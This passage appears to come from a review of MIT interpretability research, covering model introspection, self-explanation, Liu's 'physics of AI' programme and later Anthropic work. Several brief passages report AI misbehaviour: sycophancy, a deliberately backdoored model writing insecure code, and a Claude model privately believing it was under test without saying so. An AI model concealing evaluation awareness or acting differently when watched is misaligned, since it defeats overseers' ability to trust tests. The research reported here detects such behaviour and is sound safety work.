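This training could be useful in practice because a model's explanations might stay accurate as later training changes its behaviour. When the team also trained the model on warm, empathetic dialogue, which tends to make models more sycophantic, its explanations of how hints affected it changed along with its behaviour. So far, each model has learned to answer only one narrow type of question, in a fixed format.

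### Inside information

In philosophy, privileged access is a way of knowing your own mind that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Whether a language model has anything comparable depends partly on how introspection is defined. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it.

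Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would include a person who reads their own temperature off a thermometer. They require introspection to use a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could report their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words. Four GPT and Gemini models almost always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

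Those models had no training in self-explanation, so the result doesn't contradict the MIT work. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) challenges that work more directly. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself, whereas Li and colleagues had found a clear self-advantage with almost the same models. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can easily work out its own answer to an exam question without the hint, but it may find this harder with the newer study's more varied prompts.

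Other evidence favours self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do next than explanations from other model families that had given the same answer. Barez and colleagues therefore treat privileged access as a hypothesis with evidence on both sides.

A model can also have a self-advantage without anything like looking inward. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model can predict its own behaviour by simulating its own processing, which gives it access that outsiders lack but doesn't require a separate representation of its internal states. Guo and colleagues' results fit this description well, and their paper claims only that their models can report their own behaviour. Simulation is enough to predict whether a hint will sway a model, but it is less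 help in finding out what a particular activation represents.

### Reports that bypass the state

A further problem is that a model can report its internal states correctly without drawing on them, much as it can store information without using it. For example, if a unit is active on the names of cities, the model could infer that the unit is active from the word "Paris" alone.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activity of single units, attention weights and autoencoder features. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the true value with another while the model was running, the reports mostly didn't reflect the new value, especially for late layers. Training on replaced values largely fixed the problem and also made reports more accurate on unfamiliar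 kinds of text. The skill didn't transfer to units or layers outside the training data, so the method can't yet replace a search for unknown features.

Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that old labels encourage this kind of bypass. If a label describes a state that no longer occurs, the model can only predict the label from the context. Guo and colleagues succeeded with old labels, but this doesn't directly contradict Geiping's argument. They studied behaviour, which training kept fairly steady, whereas Geiping found that many internal states shift considerably.

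Geiping therefore took each label from the same run that the model was training on. Many of the questions concerned models whose layers contain dozens or hundreds of alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The models learned to report, for example, which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". When Geiping changed the choice of expert by hand, the reports usually remained more accurate than chance, which suggests that they depend at least partly on the model's real state. But sometimes two experts were almost tied, and tiny rounding differences decided between them. The model could then narrow the answer to those two but could only guess which one it had used.

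## What the groups share in people, methods and standards of proof

Andreas's group wants models to explain themselves in words, while Tegmark's group has mostly looked for shapes and laws. To help show whether such different projects have a common style, the table compares each group's typical work by the systems it studies, the form of explanation it looks for, and the evidence it accepts as success.

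| Group | Systems | Explanation sought | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (Tegmark) | Small networks trained on arithmetic; open language models such as Llama-2 | A simple law or a geometric shape | New measurements fit the law, or moving an activation within the shape changes the answer |
| Language (Andreas) | Language models, often reading about small invented worlds | A stored situation, an algorithm, or the model's own account in words | Edited activations change the text as predicted, or the account matches the model's behaviour |
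| Vision (Torralba) | Image recognition networks | A sentence about what a unit or detector responds to | The sentence predicts the response to new images |
| Alignment (Hadfield-Menell) | Image classifiers with planted flaws | The cause of a failure | People who don't know the flaw can find it with the tool |

Some papers don't fit their row. For example, in a 2023 study listed by MIT CSAIL, the vision researchers examined a transformer trained only on text. After they converted images into a form the model could take as input, some of its neurons responded to particular visual features and added related words to its predictions.

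Some of the groups study the same models. Tegmark's and Andreas's groups have both studied GPT-J and Pythia, and the vision and alignment groups have both used versions of ResNet. But researchers everywhere use these models because anyone can download them, so the overlap is weak evidence of a common style.

The groups differ more in the form their explanations take. For example, GPT-J tends to give sums that are wrong by exactly 10. Tegmark's group explained this by a circle on which numbers 10 apart share a position. Andreas's group might train the model to predict which sums it will get wrong. Torralba's group might use an agent to label the units involved, and Hadfield-Menell's might first check whether any of these methods helps someone who doesn't already know about the fault to find it.

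All four groups tend to test their methods on cases where they already know the answer. Tegmark's group built a dataset of 500 subtasks with known frequencies, Andreas's group used beakers with known contents, and the other two groups planted faults in image networks. This is the clearest similarity in the table, but the purposes differ: the physicists wanted to test a theory of learning, while the vision and alignment researchers wanted to evaluate tools. The practice is also common outside these groups. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained a model to write insecure code.

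### Liu's account of physics-like research

Ziming Liu, Tegmark's PhD student from 2021 to 2025, has written several essays on how the physicists work, though others in the group may not share his views.

In the 2023 essay *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, Liu wrote that a theory should summarize past observations compactly and predict new ones. To make a theory physics-like, Liu wants researchers to stay close to real behaviour, keep only the variables that matter, ask how a system changes over time, prefer a clear mental picture to mathematical rigour, and run controlled experiments. They don't need to use equations from physics.

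Liu's example is grokking. Liu guessed that the important variable was how many training examples the network had memorized, but could not measure this and used the weight norm instead. The resulting theory predicted that halving the weight decay would double the time the network takes to generalize.

Liu also cites a 1964 article in *Science* for the rule that a good theory must be one that could be proved wrong. The prediction about weight decay could have failed but largely held. Other mechanisms lead to a similar law, though, so the result didn't confirm the cause Liu had in mind.

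In December 2025, Liu's *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* compared the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the planets' positions before Kepler found the laws of their motion and Newton explained them. Liu thinks it is too early to look for AI's version of Newton's mechanics and wants researchers to collect more phenomena first, ideally in toy models that run in one notebook on an ordinary processor.

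Liu blames publication culture for the shortage of such work. Liu thinks conferences favour large gains in performance or a compelling story, so researchers throw away observations that offer neither. Liu admits to spending far too much time packaging results as stories, and mentions that readers were puzzled by the origins of the paper on superposition and scaling, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025.

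A month later, in *Physics of AI* (2026), Liu reduced the programme to the question of which models, trained on which data, show which phenomena. Liu calls some phenomena biology-like, such as the appearance of a particular algorithm or representation, and these often depend on the data. The phenomena Liu calls physics-like, such as the spread of sizes among a weight matrix's eigenvalues or singular values, often don't.

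By this division, much of the best-known work from Tegmark's group is biology-like, because the maps in Llama-2, the truth direction and the circle of weekdays all depend on what the training text was about. The theory Liu developed with Gore's group, that superposition gives all language models the same scaling exponents, is much closer to the physics-like kind.

### How Liu separates physics from interpretability

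In *What's the difference* (2026), Liu explains why this work needs its own name. Liu writes that some people regard interpretability as pleasant storytelling and others as rigorous but useless mathematics. It is often unclear whether a study shows a cause or a correlation, though Liu credits mechanistic interpretability with trying to fix this. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide when an explanation is complete.

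The physics of AI is supposed to avoid these problems by first recording phenomena faithfully and then connecting what happens at different levels, from single weights to the whole network. Liu thinks this should be easier than physics because AI researchers can observe every weight and already know the rules by which training changes it, while physicists need microscopes or telescopes and have to guess the laws of nature.

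*Physics of AI* responds to the problem of completeness with a modest personal criterion for understanding, that predictions broadly agree with new experiments, and sometimes a matching trend is enough. Liu also admits to having no idea yet how to find simple, useful explanations that connect the levels. Those connections are a main part of what should distinguish the programme from interpretability, so the two differ mostly in intention for now. Liu would accept the name "interpretability" for the programme if the field broadened the term's meaning.

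The essay also replies to people who doubt that results from small models apply to large ones. Liu expects a phenomenon to become stronger, become weaker, or turn into a different phenomenon as models grow. The critics have the second outcome in mind, while Liu is betting on the other two. Including the third makes Liu's claim hard to disprove. If an effect is missing from a large model, one can always suppose that it has turned into something else, unless the researcher predicted what it would become. Liu's own standard of risky predictions requires such a prediction each time.

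Liu's thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science* (2025), also has a more practical aim. Besides studying existing networks, Liu developed ways to build new ones that should be easier to understand, including Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which are inspired by mathematics, and a brain-inspired training method that encourages separate modules.

The other groups describe their aims differently. Andreas wants models that describe themselves accurately, partly, as Zewe reports, so that people can build models better suited to their purpose. Tamar Rott Shaham, who co-led the work on MAIA, told MIT CSAIL that the goal was an AI researcher that runs interpretability experiments by itself. In *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, Casper asked why so much research had produced so few tools for real problems. Liu wants the field to tolerate insights that have no use yet. The 1/m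 law for superposition could therefore satisfy Liu and disappoint Casper, since it predicts the average loss but doesn't help anyone find a fault in a particular model.

### Papers across the groups

The joint paper "The Clock and the Pizza" is the clearest example of the two approaches combined. All four authors worked at MIT. IAIFI partly supported Tegmark and Liu, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported Andreas. Zhong and colleagues asked which algorithm a network runs, as Andreas's group later did for lists of shuffles. They answered partly by mapping the settings that lead to each algorithm, much like the phase diagrams in the physicists' work on grokking. They also recommended that other researchers draw such maps as well as describe single solutions.

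The language and vision groups have worked together more regularly. Andreas and Torralba co-wrote four of the five recent papers on MIT CSAIL's page, including one on automatically finding the parts of a vision model that together detect a concept. They also worked together on SAIA, the agent that checks its conclusions before stopping.

Andreas has also written with Hadfield-Menell and Casper, on cases where a model's output disagrees with a probe of its activations. That connects the language group to all three others. Torralba, however, has not co-written any of the papers here with Tegmark or Hadfield-Menell.

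*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) connects Tegmark's and Hadfield-Menell's groups through its argument that outside auditors need access to a model's weights. Nine of its 21 authors gave an MIT affiliation. The paper reviews existing evidence and safeguards, so it shows that the two groups agree on why internals matter, but not that they study them in the same way.

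The 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability is weaker evidence of a common MIT position. Only three of its 29 authors, Casper, Michaud and Tegmark, are listed at MIT. In the review, Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding by both the predictions it allows and its practical use, which combines Liu's criterion with Casper's. But they state that the review doesn't necessarily reflect each author's views.

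### Shared institutes

Three of the groups belong to CSAIL and Tegmark belongs to IAIFI, but the two institutes have people in common. Bill Freeman, a computer vision researcher on IAIFI's steering committee, wrote the textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024) with Torralba and Isola, according to IAIFI's *News Archive*.

IAIFI membership indicates little about how someone studies language models, because much of the institute's research uses AI to do physics. According to MIT News, this includes processing Large Hadron Collider data in real time and improving the LIGO gravitational-wave experiment. IAIFI also spans five universities. In 2023, 11 of its 26 senior members came from MIT's physics department, according to Williams and Thaler (2023) in *Deep Learning + Deep Thinking = Deeper Understanding*.

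### Partners and parallels elsewhere

Many of the projects depended on people outside MIT. The SAIA team included researchers from the Open University of Catalonia, Louisiana Tech and Northeastern. Marks was at Northeastern when he studied truth in language models with Tegmark, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped test sparse autoencoders. In the work on self-explanation, first author Belinda Li and Andreas each listed two affiliations, MIT CSAIL and Transluce.

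David Bau of Northeastern connects the groups more than most people at MIT do. Bau wrote *Network Dissection* with Torralba in 2017 and co-wrote three of the five papers on MIT CSAIL's page, two of them with Andreas. Bau also co-wrote the audit paper and the review of open problems with Tegmark and Casper.

The physics approach isn't unique to MIT either. The Simons Foundation funds a collaboration that treats AI as a complex physical system and studies how data, training and network design interact. None of its 17 listed members is at MIT. Its director, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, argues for this approach in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes to combine physics, neuroscience and AI.

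In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues published an even closer parallel, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. They point to exactly solvable toy problems, simplified limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple laws such as scaling laws, ways to separate the effects of training settings, and behaviour that many systems share. Like Liu, they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own work to physics.

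None of the 14 authors gave an MIT affiliation, but one of them, Michaud, led the work on the quantization model in Tegmark's group and has since moved to the Astera Institute.

Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the basic rules of training and makes unambiguous quantitative statements. Liu thinks it is too early for such a theory and accepts qualitative insights. Michaud supports Simon's programme, although he and Liu wrote several papers together in the same group at MIT.

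The MIT groups also have ties to different research communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two interpretability communities that developed in parallel, one within natural language processing and one that called itself mechanistic. Andreas's group grew out of the first, while Casper, Michaud and Tegmark helped write the second community's list of open problems.

These labels are a poor guide to the evidence, though. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that "mechanistic" in its narrowest technical sense requires a claim about causes. The 2021 beaker study tested such a claim by exchanging activations between texts, while the 2023 study of maps in Llama-2 relied mainly on probes and intervened on only a few neurons.

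### Work that continued elsewhere

Several of the younger researchers have moved to other institutions. Liu is now an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, where he plans to teach a course on the physics of AI. Gurnee and Kantamneni, who worked with Tegmark on what language models represent, have joined Anthropic.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a Claude model is ready to put into words. The logit lens, which Wu and colleagues used at MIT, works badly in early layers, because they represent things differently from the last one. The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this with a matrix J:

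J = average of (change in a final activation / small change in this layer's activation)

The average covers the current and all later positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's output vectors, as in the logit lens. This gives a list of words that h tends to make the model write, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer.

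They tested the idea by suppressing these representations. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. In some safety tests, the lens showed words like "fake", and removing the corresponding representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. The basic lens can find only concepts that fit in a single token.

This standard of evidence is similar to the one in the MIT papers on truth and weekdays, where moving an activation had to change the answer. But the similarity doesn't show that the method came from MIT, because only two of the 16 authors are known from Tegmark's group and researchers at Anthropic had long used interventions of their own.

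In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Kantamneni is also a joint first author of this paper, and Marks is the last author. The researchers start with two copies of a model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

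Andreas's group trained its explainers on answers from other interpretability tools, including those tools' mistakes. The Anthropic method doesn't need such answers, but it also doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't written that it did, and the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.
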